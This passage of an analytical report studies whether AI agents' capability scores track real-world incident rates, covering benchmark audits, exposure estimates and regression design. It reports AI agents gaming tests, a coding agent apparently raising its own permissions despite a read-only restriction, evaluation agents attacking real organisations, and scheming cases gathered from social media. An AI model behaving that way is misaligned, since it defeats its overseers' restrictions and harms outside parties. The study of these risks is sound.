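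The horizon is very imprecise for the strongest models. Version 1.1 of the test suite, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it hard to put an upper bound on its ability. METR says readings above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

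The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are a more serious warning because they depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure (95% interval of 5 to 40 hours), 71 hours if evaluators discard those attempts (13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

In the running example, the choice between these rules can change the result. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, which is very close to forcing a way past a deliberate restriction. If a tendency to cheat also causes incidents, METR's usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures lowers the scores of the models that cause more incidents, and capability will tend to look safer than it is. Counting the same attempts as successes shifts the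 result in the opposite direction. A study should run the comparison under both rules wherever METR publishes both figures.

METR has since replaced the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker on work that needs judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human work week. The 16-hour limit applies to the old suite, but most models in the 2025 and early 2026 incidents were scored on that suite. Mixing scores from the two suites would be a mistake, because a model's horizon can change with the tasks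 used. When METR moved to version 1.1, it attributed the changes in horizons mainly to the different tasks and to random noise.

Equal increases in time horizon also don't mean equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For the AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Using the models' rank order avoids this problem but ignores how far apart the models are.

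A test of the specific skill should in principle be the best predictor. In the running example, that test is Singh and colleagues' obstacle score, which already distinguishes between models that perform similarly on ordinary tasks. However, the study can't use an incident if nobody has run the test on the model involved.

It seems sensible to make the obstacle score the main measure and repeat the analysis with a general index for the models that have no obstacle score. Researchers should make this choice before they see the incident counts, because if they try ten scores and report the one with the strongest link to incidents, they will probably find a link even if none exists.

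### Errors in the scores themselves

Two audits from 2026 suggest that the scores also contain large errors. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 agents on the airline part of τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The agents' average score was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% on the sound tasks, counting only tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five.

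Errors in capability scores distort a ranking mainly when they affect some models more than others. An error that halves every score does little harm. Kirgis and colleagues list several uneven errors. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of the task collections that METR uses, lowered the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. METR (2026) found that leaving out its public tasks cuts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40% but barely changes those of most other models.

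Scores can be too high as well. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 traces (records of agents' attempts) from 15 benchmarks, looking for attempts that earned credit without the intended skill. In Frontier Science, 67.0% of the audited traces had this fault, mostly because the agent found the paper the question came from and copied its solution. Five other sets of traces had no such cases. In five examples that allowed a fair comparison, the shortcut raised the score by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest increase came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission.

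For five of the benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, Shao and colleagues audited only traces that already looked suspicious, so these percentages don't describe the benchmarks as a whole. They found the fault in four of the 52 traces from Terminal-Bench. This is mildly reassuring for the running example, because a version of that benchmark supplied many of the original tasks for the obstacle test. Their automated detector also missed about a quarter of the copied solutions in a hand-checked sample, so some of the counts may be too low.

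If the errors are random, they weaken any link between scores and incidents by a predictable amount:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability*

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. With a reliability of 0.64, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.4 even if the incident data had no errors.

Even an accurate pass rate can leave out the behaviour that leads to incidents. On the sound τ-Bench tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to break the airline's policy when simulated customers pushed for an exception. Where evaluators publish their logs, a count of damaging actions might predict incidents better than the overall score.

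### What an incident report would need to contain

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan list what investigators need to know to find the cause of an agent incident. They divide causes into the system's design, its surroundings (such as a faulty tool or a malicious web page), and the agent's errors in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. They propose that every report include some of this information, and that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep the more sensitive material and give it to investigators on request. Much of this information would fill the gaps that make it hard to match an incident to a model and its capability score, although the proposal wasn't meant for checking those scores.

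| Step in the match | In every report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| **Model and version** | Exact model and system version; links to public documentation | A log of changes in each version |
| **Scaffold** | Settings that aren't sensitive | The scaffold's code and the logs of its parts |
| **Permissions** | Each tool, the actions it allows and the access it requires | How the agent got access; the tool's state before and after |
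| **Safeguards** | Relevant parts of the logs, with private details removed | Complete logs, including the output of filters |
| **Score** | Nothing | Access to the same model version and settings |

The access in the last row could help with models that have no public score, because an investigator who can run the same version under the same settings can also give it the obstacle test. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose such access only for incidents serious enough to justify it, so it would provide scores for a few important cases rather than a whole dataset.

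Complete logs would mostly help with coding incidents, because they could show whether the agent had noticed a restriction before it acted. But unless somebody notices the incident early and saves the logs, they could be gone before the public hears about it. When the framework appeared in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers had agreements under which developers stored nothing. The median delay before disclosure in Manifold's ledger is 70 days.

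Disclosing the exact model and version would help researchers most in matching an incident to a capability score. It is also the easiest detail to publish, because it takes one line and reveals nothing about the user. If every disclosure in Manifold's ledger had included it, researchers could have looked for a score for all 59 incidents instead of about seven.

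## Estimating how much the agents were used

Matching gives each model a number of incidents, but a high number may only mean that many people use the model. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) put OpenAI's agent Codex at 5 million weekly users in early June. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), put it at 20 million by late August. Even if Codex was just as safe in late August, and people used it and reported its failures in the same way, the databases would have gained about four times as many Codex incidents a week as in early June.

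Dividing both sides of the formula introduced earlier by exposure removes the effect of popularity:

*recorded incidents / exposure = incident rate × reporting probability*

Using it requires an estimate of exposure for each agent.

### A method for patchy data

Mengesha and colleagues' method estimates trends in harm and exposure from whatever public data exist. It starts with a question of the kind described earlier, specifying the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe.

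The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of these two estimates. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in four tiers. The best is a direct count from an authoritative source. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources into an estimate or, failing that, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains.

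Two trends, in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure, determine the classification:

| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

If the data don't establish the direction of both trends, the question is "unclassifiable". The labels describe direction, not size, so total harm can grow a lot under a "mitigating" trend.

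### Chatbots and self-harm, with exposure included

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 2.4 million harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. These numbers look alarming on their own, without a measure of exposure, which here means all conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues scaled up ChatGPT's user numbers to cover all chatbots, which gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation in any given week, as OpenAI had reported for its own users.

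The paper estimates the number of harmful conversations by multiplying each month's total by the share of bad replies. Based on OpenAI's figures, it puts this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant conversations** | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| **Harmful conversations** | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
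| **Harmful share** | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm per conversation therefore fell to a little over half its former level while total harm rose. (Dividing the rounded factors, 1.7 by 3, gives 0.57, and the paper prints 0.55.)

All four totals are rough. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, and simulated many combinations. This gave 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The unclassifiable figure is high mainly because a cautious rule shifts weight to it when the direction of a trend is in doubt. Without that rule, the same inputs would give about 82% for mitigating.

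This case supports using incidents as outcome data less strongly than it may seem to. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a share of bad replies, so errors in the number of users largely cancel out of the rate. The fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's measurements of how its models replied in challenging conversations about self-harm. Those measurements are closer to test results than to records of harm, and the incident databases supplied only a minimum far below the estimates. Checking a safety test against this trend would largely mean comparing one set of test results with another.

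### Where the method works well, and where it fails

The data are much better for self-driving cars, because American rules require companies to report certain crashes and miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimate that the cars drove about 57 million and 187 million miles. Crashes almost doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The method gives a 91% probability that the trend is mitigating, but the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from milestones announced by one company, Waymo.

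Usage is hardest to estimate for cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms led to data breaches, but ultimately gave no figure. Nobody knows how many attacks fail, because attackers don't announce their attempts and firms rarely disclose the ones they stop. The lack of a usable denominator is another reason to keep misuse out of the main count in a study of agents.

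Even a bias that is stable over time, and so matters less when comparing two periods, can distort a comparison between agents if it affects one agent more than the other.

### Users, hours, runs or actions?

User numbers are the easiest usage data to find but probably the least suitable for agents, because the average user in June 2026 represented more exposure than the average user in January. Help Net Security reported that about half of Codex users had more than one task running at once by early June, up from less than a third in mid-April. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues from OpenAI and academia, found that more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours also rose almost tenfold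 in the first half of 2026.

The definition of a user can also change. Some of OpenAI's milestones in July covered both Codex and a related product, ChatGPT Work, so part of the rise from 5 million to 20 million may come from counting more products.

Hours of use have a similar problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but a person can spend one hour supervising four agents or waiting for one. The agent's own working time is a better measure, and it varies widely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of work before Claude Code stopped was about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by early January.

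Actions are easier to define, since each use of a tool leaves an entry in a log. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analyses 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Anthropic counted individual calls because it has no reliable way to join customers' separate requests into runs. But most actions could never cause an incident. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that reads twice as many files before each risky step will have a lower incident rate per action, even if it is no safer.

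Tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, are a poor unit for the same reason. A model that reasons at greater length uses more of them on the same job.

The sizes of the units are easiest to compare when figures for several of them are available for one product. MirTesen's *Масштабное исследование GitHub Copilot раскрыло особенности ИИ-агентов в кодинге*, a brief second-hand account of a research paper, in Russian, gives figures for GitHub's coding assistant in June 2026: 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions, 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens. If those figures are right, users averaged about four sessions each that month, and sessions averaged about 59 calls each.

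The run, meaning one task from the request until the agent stops, is probably the best main unit. Capability scores usually give a success rate per attempt, so a rate per run describes much the same thing in ordinary use. An incident also tends to happen within one run. But runs differ in length, and this can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
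| **Runs** | 1 million | 1 million |
| **Actions per run** | 20 | 100 |
| **Incidents** | 10 | 20 |
| **Incidents per million runs** | 10 | 20 |
| **Incidents per million actions** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

B has twice as many incidents per run but less than half as many per action. If people give longer tasks to more capable agents, as seems likely, a study could find that capability increases incidents per run but reduces them per action. Researchers should compare runs of similar length where they can, and otherwise publish both rates.

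### Exposure for a particular model

Most published usage figures cover a whole product, but capability scores are for individual models. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agent sessions on the software platform GitHub, is more useful because it records the model for about three-quarters of sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for 25.9% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 17.4% and GPT-5.3-Codex for 9.5%. Within this dataset, Sonnet 4.6 was therefore used in about 2.7 times as many sessions as GPT-5.3-Codex, unless the sessions with no recorded model differ a lot from the rest.

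The dataset contains 28.5 million tool calls, or about 46 per session with a usable log, so a researcher can calculate rates per run and per action. But GitHub's own Copilot agent made 98.8% of the recorded workflow runs, while the deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS involved Claude Code and Cursor. Dividing incidents from those products by Copilot sessions would make sense only if people chose among the models in similar proportions in each product.

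Monitoring the tools that agents connect to provides a wider view. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) monitors 177,000 tools and gives some idea of what agents can do and where their use is concentrated. It describes tool monitoring as a complement to studies by the platforms, which have the depth that tool monitoring lacks.

The denominator must also cover the same kind of use as the incident count. This study counts agents that work with little or no approval of each step, but Claude Code asks for approval by default. Anthropic found that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% among users who had run 750 sessions. If researchers count only incidents without step-by-step approval but divide by all sessions, the rate will be too low, especially for products whose users approve the most steps.

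For the running example, the ideal denominator is the number of runs in which the agent meets an unexpected obstacle, but no public source provides it. The closest figure may be Anthropic's list of reasons why Claude Code stopped on its own. In 12% of those cases, it stopped to ask for missing credentials or access. This measure leaves out the agents that matter most here, those that work around missing access without stopping to ask. A study could instead use all runs, assuming that each agent meets obstacles about equally often, and check the result against agents that do similar work.

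Any estimate of exposure needs a date, whatever its unit, because agent use can change quickly. In the four weeks to 10 August, Codex use grew by 20.8% and Claude Code use by 5.2%, according to tracking data cited by Huxiu, which changed the ratio between them by about 15%. Use inside AI companies can grow faster still, as Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which measures use by what it would cost an outside customer. Researchers should therefore match each month's incidents with that month's use rather than a yearly average.

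### An index of incidents and usage

Insurers would like an AI equivalent of road deaths per vehicle mile. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to build one for advanced AI as a whole, using yearly data from 2023 to 2025.

Its incident index averages four series. One counts AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, and another counts lawsuits about such systems. The other two combine OpenAI's and Anthropic's own disclosures, such as banned accounts, content removals and reports to an American child-protection centre. The usage index averages Gemini users, ChatGPT users, ChatGPT messages, tokens and business spending on access to models, counting the spending twice. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 variations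 that left out one or two series.

Besides the changes in AIID's reporting mentioned earlier, the study acknowledges several biases in these data:

- The company figures rise when a company invests in detection, and they include harm that the company prevented.
- Lawsuits depend on the legal market as well as on harm.
- Google adds tokens with every search, which is hardly agent use.
- Consumer products dominate the usage index, although the study is mainly about business agents.

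Leaving out one series at a time can't reveal a bias that several series share. For example, if people report a smaller share of incidents, the ratio falls even if AI is no safer.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Business spending grew 25-fold in two years, and the ratio of AIID incidents to spending fell to 8.7% of its starting value. The only comparison that takes both numerator and denominator from one company covers a single year, 2024 to 2025, and shows much less change. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only to about 88% of its starting value, though better detection could have raised the moderation figures and hidden some improvement. Usage probably grew faster than recorded incidents. The index pools all models, so it does not help rank agents.

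### Two rates with known exposure

Exposure is easiest to count in tests, where the tester can log every run. Even then, two rates may not be comparable.

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Allowing for chance in a sample of this size, the 95% interval is about 4.5% to 14%. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 runs and describes three incidents in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. That is about 2 per 100,000 runs, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.

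AISI's rate is almost 4,000 times as high, but the two organisations counted different things under different conditions.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including failed attempts | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems |
| **Unit in the count** | Runs with at least one such action | Incidents, one of which involved four runs |
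| **Internet access** | Open by design | Possible in the runs reviewed; open by mistake in the incidents |
| **Task** | One challenge, sometimes set up so that the agent believed it had no permitted solution | A large collection of evaluations |

Counting runs instead of incidents, as AISI did, doubles Anthropic's figure to six, or about 4 per 100,000. The other differences are harder to correct for. For example, Anthropic's definition would not cover AISI's most serious case, an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused.

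AISI's 8% also depends on which models it tested most. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. More runs with Mythos 5 would probably have raised the overall rate even if every model behaved the same. The intervals are also too narrow because they assume that the runs were independent. But in AISI's tests, one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, and four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company.

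Anthropic's later work shows how much the denominator can change a rate. In August, the company found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million is less than one per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the original rate, even though the number of incidents had risen. The added transcripts included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and logs from subordinate agents. Many of those agents probably had no reason to attack anyone and no way to reach a real target, so including them lowers the rate without showing that the models are safer.

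Mythos 5 was involved in incidents at both organisations, but Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number of runs for each model. A fair comparison would need the number of Mythos 5 runs in which the agent could reach the internet and was told to break into something. Both organisations would also have to count failed attempts in the same way.

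## Testing whether capability scores track incident rates

A researcher who has incident counts, capability scores and usage estimates for several models can test whether the incident rate rises or falls with the score. No published study appears to have done this for AI agents. The statistics are fairly simple, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting a link or the lack of one.

### The simplest model

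Poisson regression is the standard method for counts of rare events. For each model, it predicts the number of records like this:

*log(expected records) = a + b × score + log(exposure)*

The constant *a* is the log of the recorded incident rate for a model with a score of zero. The study's goal is to estimate the coefficient *b*. If *b* is 0.2 for every 10 points on the obstacle test, each extra 10 points is associated with about 22% more recorded incidents per run, because e^0.2 is about 1.22. A negative *b* would mean fewer recorded incidents per run at higher scores.

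The last term, the offset, has no coefficient to estimate and builds in the assumption that doubling the runs doubles the incidents. Suppose one model scores 60% and completes 10 million runs, while another scores 80% and completes 20 million. If *b* is zero, the second model should have twice as many records. If *b* is 0.2 per 10 points, it should have about three times as many (2 × e^0.4).

Poisson regression also assumes that incidents happen independently, so that the variance of a count equals its mean. But agent incidents tend to cluster, as when several of AISI's test agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left online. Negative binomial regression, a common alternative, allows for clustering by setting the variance to *mean + α × mean²*. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it for deepfake incidents in AIID, with an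 *α* of 1.5. For a model with three expected incidents, that raises the variance from 3 to 16.5, so a count of eight would be surprising under Poisson regression but fairly ordinary under negative binomial regression. The exposure data used for the offset can be rough. The paper estimated exposure from the number of stars that GitHub users had given to eight deepfake programs.

### When reporting rises with the score

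The regression describes records, and the number of records also depends on the reporting probability. Suppose *b* is now the true effect of the score on the incident rate, and the log of the reporting probability is *c + d × score*. The model becomes:

*log(expected records) = (a + c) + (b + d) × score + log(exposure)*

The data reveal only the sum *b + d*. Three very different situations can therefore produce identical records:

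| True effect on incidents (*b*) | Effect on reporting (*d*) | Effect in the records (*b + d*) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2: capable agents are safer | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0: capability makes no difference | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| +0.4: capable agents are more dangerous | −0.2 | +0.2 |

More incidents would not solve this problem. They would only measure the 0.2 more precisely.

To separate the two effects, a researcher needs information about reporting that doesn't come from the incident counts. Abraham and colleagues added Google searches for "deepfake" to their regression as a measure of public attention. The equivalent for agents might be the number of news stories about each model. This works only if attention and capability aren't too closely correlated. If every high-scoring model is famous, the regression can't separate the effect of capability from that of attention. Comparing large and small models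 from one company should help, since they share a brand and a disclosure policy, but the press may still pay more attention to the flagship.

Data on self-driving cars suggest that public incident databases can track known outcomes poorly. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of collisions with the monthly number of self-driving incidents in AIID and found a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for late reports raised the correlation to at most 0.20. They also used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion", and the two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

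This result is a bad sign for using AIID as outcome data, but the comparison is a harsh test. AIID had between zero and four such incidents a month, so chance would have weakened the correlation even if editors had picked collisions at random. Some of its cases also happened outside California or involved Teslas with a human supervising. A study of agents would compare each model's total incidents, which should be less noisy than monthly counts.

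### Other differences between models

Models with different scores also differ in how people use them. Five of these differences could create or hide a link between scores and incidents.

| Difference | Why it may go with a higher score | Likely effect on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions** | People trust stronger agents with more access | More |
| **Task difficulty** | Stronger agents get longer and messier jobs | More |
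| **Safeguards** | Developers may restrict their strongest models more | Fewer |
| **User skill** | Experts may switch to new models first | Unclear: they spot mistakes, but may approve more actions automatically |
| **Calendar time** | Newer models tend to score higher | Unclear: use, reporting and products all change |

Whether to adjust for these differences depends on the question. If people give an agent access to live databases because it scored well, the extra access is one way capability leads to incidents. An insurer who only wants to know whether high scores predict claims should leave permissions out of the regression. A developer who wants to know whether a better model would be safer in the same job should include them. The two analyses could produce opposite results.

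Task mix is a particular problem because a test gives its tasks fixed weights. As *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out, a 1% failure rate in a rare category has a very different effect in deployment from the same rate in a common one. Two models could have the same overall score but different incident rates if customers mostly use one of them for the work it does badly.

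Calendar time can even reverse the result. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the rise in AI Index totals, from 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025, as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety assurance. Capability scores also rose in those years, so a regression on the yearly totals would suggest that capability increases incidents, while a regression on the falling ratio of incidents to usage in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* would suggest the opposite. Neither result would be good evidence, because anything that grew steadily over the same period would fit equally well. A better regression has a separate constant for each month, so that it compares only models that people were using at the same time.

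### Autonomy and harm in AIR

Among the 336 AIR records in which a generative system acted, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. This rise is easy to mistake for an effect of autonomy. The table splits these records by source. "Field records" combine AIR's in-the-wild and safety-failure classes, and the row below combines the other two.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
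|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All records with realised harm** | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Field records | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| **Field records as a share of all records** | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |

At every level of autonomy, harm is common in field records (86%, 100%, 77% and 91%) and rare in disclosures and demonstrations. The overall share of records with harm rises with autonomy mainly because field records make up 8% of the assistant group but 56% of the fully autonomous group. Security researchers have published many weaknesses in assistants.

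Giving all four groups the same source mix removes its effect on the comparison. Field records make up 94 of the 336 records, or 28%. For assistants, the adjusted share is 0.28 × 6/7 + 0.72 × 1/76, or about 25%. The same calculation gives 28% for approval-gated systems, 22% for semi-autonomous systems and 31% for fully autonomous ones, so most of the gradient disappears. Kumar and colleagues did a similar calculation with all four source classes and the full catalogue, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

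The adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless. The approval-gated group has only two field records, and none of these percentages is an incident rate, because AIR has no data on how many runs each kind of system completed. A study of capability scores could easily make the same mistake if it counted researchers' findings as incidents and researchers had tested some models much more heavily than others.

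### A fivefold rise in reports from X

The Loss of Control Observatory has found a sharp rise in reports of misbehaving agents. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe its method and early results. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, and they also count related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Their data come from screenshots and shared chatbot conversations on X:

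1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a conversation.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. This left 183,420, which the researchers treat as transcripts that might report scheming.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence for which an ordinary error is a less plausible explanation. Only 895 posts reached it.
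4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

The scoring is reasonably consistent. On 52 test posts, two human reviewers had a weighted kappa of 0.70, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a model that gave slightly lower scores would have excluded about three-quarters of them.

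| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| **Posts that passed the first screening** | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| **Posts with a negative reaction to AI** | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Comparing incidents with other posts controls for some changes in attention. Incidents per screened post almost tripled. If people had only posted more about scheming, incidents should have grown about 1.7 times, as the other posts did.

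The 4.9-fold rise in the daily incident count is not adjusted for how much people used agents. If agent use also grew 4.9 times in those months, the rate of incidents per use didn't change. Growth on that scale is plausible, since Codex's reported user numbers quadrupled in under three months in mid-2026. The count is also not adjusted for the quality of the evidence people post. If users learned to include screenshots of the agent's commands, complaints that were once too vague to count would be counted as incidents. The researchers' very small p-values show that the daily count really rose but don't identify the cause.

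Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the rise coincided with several releases, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the agent framework OpenClaw in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. They don't attribute the rise to these releases, and they leave open whether it came from more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave. Releases were so frequent that almost any jump in the count would have followed one.

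Later figures also fit poorly with the idea that incidents simply rise with capability. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's total. If the observatory's method stayed the same, June had only about half as many incidents as the study's last month, even though newer models had come out in between.

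### Fewer blunders, more oversteps

The two opposing effects of capability in the running example correspond to two kinds of incident. A blunder happens when the agent misunderstands the task or the situation, and an overstep happens when it understands a restriction well enough to get around it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give examples of both. Antigravity's erasure of the D: drive looks like a blunder. OpenAI's Codex appears to have overstepped when, running in read-only mode, it reportedly noted that it was not allowed to write files, then raised its own permissions and wrote one. The Codex case closely resembles the one with the read-only folder in the obstacle test, except that the restriction on Codex was deliberate.

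Suppose each 20-point increase in the obstacle score halves the rate of blunders and doubles the rate of oversteps. The figures below are invented and show incidents per million runs.

| Score | Blunders | Oversteps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 1 | 8 | 9 |

A regression on the total would give a *b* of zero, even though capability strongly affects both kinds of incident. A study of only the two weaker models would conclude that capability reduces incidents, and a study of only the two stronger models would conclude that it increases them. Later studies could therefore contradict earlier ones just because the models had improved.

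A study should run separate regressions for oversteps and blunders. The coding sheet described earlier classifies an incident as an overstep if the agent got past a deliberate restriction, and as a blunder if a misread instruction or a technical fault caused it. Cases without logs will often remain unclear. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the most severe cases in their data, including several deletions, could result from limited ability. They expect that explanation to become less plausible as models improve, and suggest tracking whether a growing share of incidents looks deliberate.

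*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst incidents have become more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. This is weak evidence about capability, because the worst of many incidents will usually be worse than the worst of a few. If usage grows 19-fold, the worst incident will probably be more severe even if the average run is no more dangerous. The wrongful-death cases also involve chatbots rather than agents that take actions through tools.

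### How many incidents the test needs

Suppose two models have completed the same number of runs, and a researcher wants to know whether one has twice the incident rate of the other. If it does, it should account for two-thirds of the incidents, rather than the half expected if the rates were equal. The researcher therefore needs enough incidents to distinguish between these two shares.

By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and at most a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. The number of incidents it needs is approximately:

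*n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²*

Here *p* is the more dangerous model's expected share. With *p* at two-thirds, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.40, or 1.38, and the bottom is 0.167. Squaring the result gives about 68 incidents for the two models together. Other differences need very different numbers:

| True ratio of incident rates | Incidents needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 194 |
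| 2 | 68 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 19 |

AIR has at most 29 harmful incidents from ordinary agent use. If they all involved two equally used models, they would be enough to detect a threefold difference in incident rates but probably not a twofold one. But the model and version are public for only about seven of the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger. With seven incidents, only a split of seven to none would be statistically significant, and if one model had twice the other's incident rate, that split would occur about 6% of the time.

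Using more models doesn't avoid the problem, since precision depends mainly on the total number of incidents and the spread of the scores. If 29 incidents come from models whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of *b* is about 1/√29, or 0.19 per 10 points. An estimate of zero would have a 95% interval from 30% fewer to 44% more incidents per 10 points. Over 20 points, the interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the incident rate, so finding no link in a study of this size would be very weak evidence that none exists.

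All these numbers are based on the assumptions that incidents are coded without error, exposure is known, and incidents are independent. If incidents are clustered, more are needed, and testing blunders and oversteps separately requires enough incidents of each type.

### Designs that remove some of the confounding

Researchers can avoid many of the differences between products by comparing incidents per run before and after a company changes the model in its coding agent. The brand, most of the users and much of the scaffold stay the same. The main weakness of this comparison is that a launch also brings press coverage and new features, and users may try harder tasks because they expect the new model to handle them.

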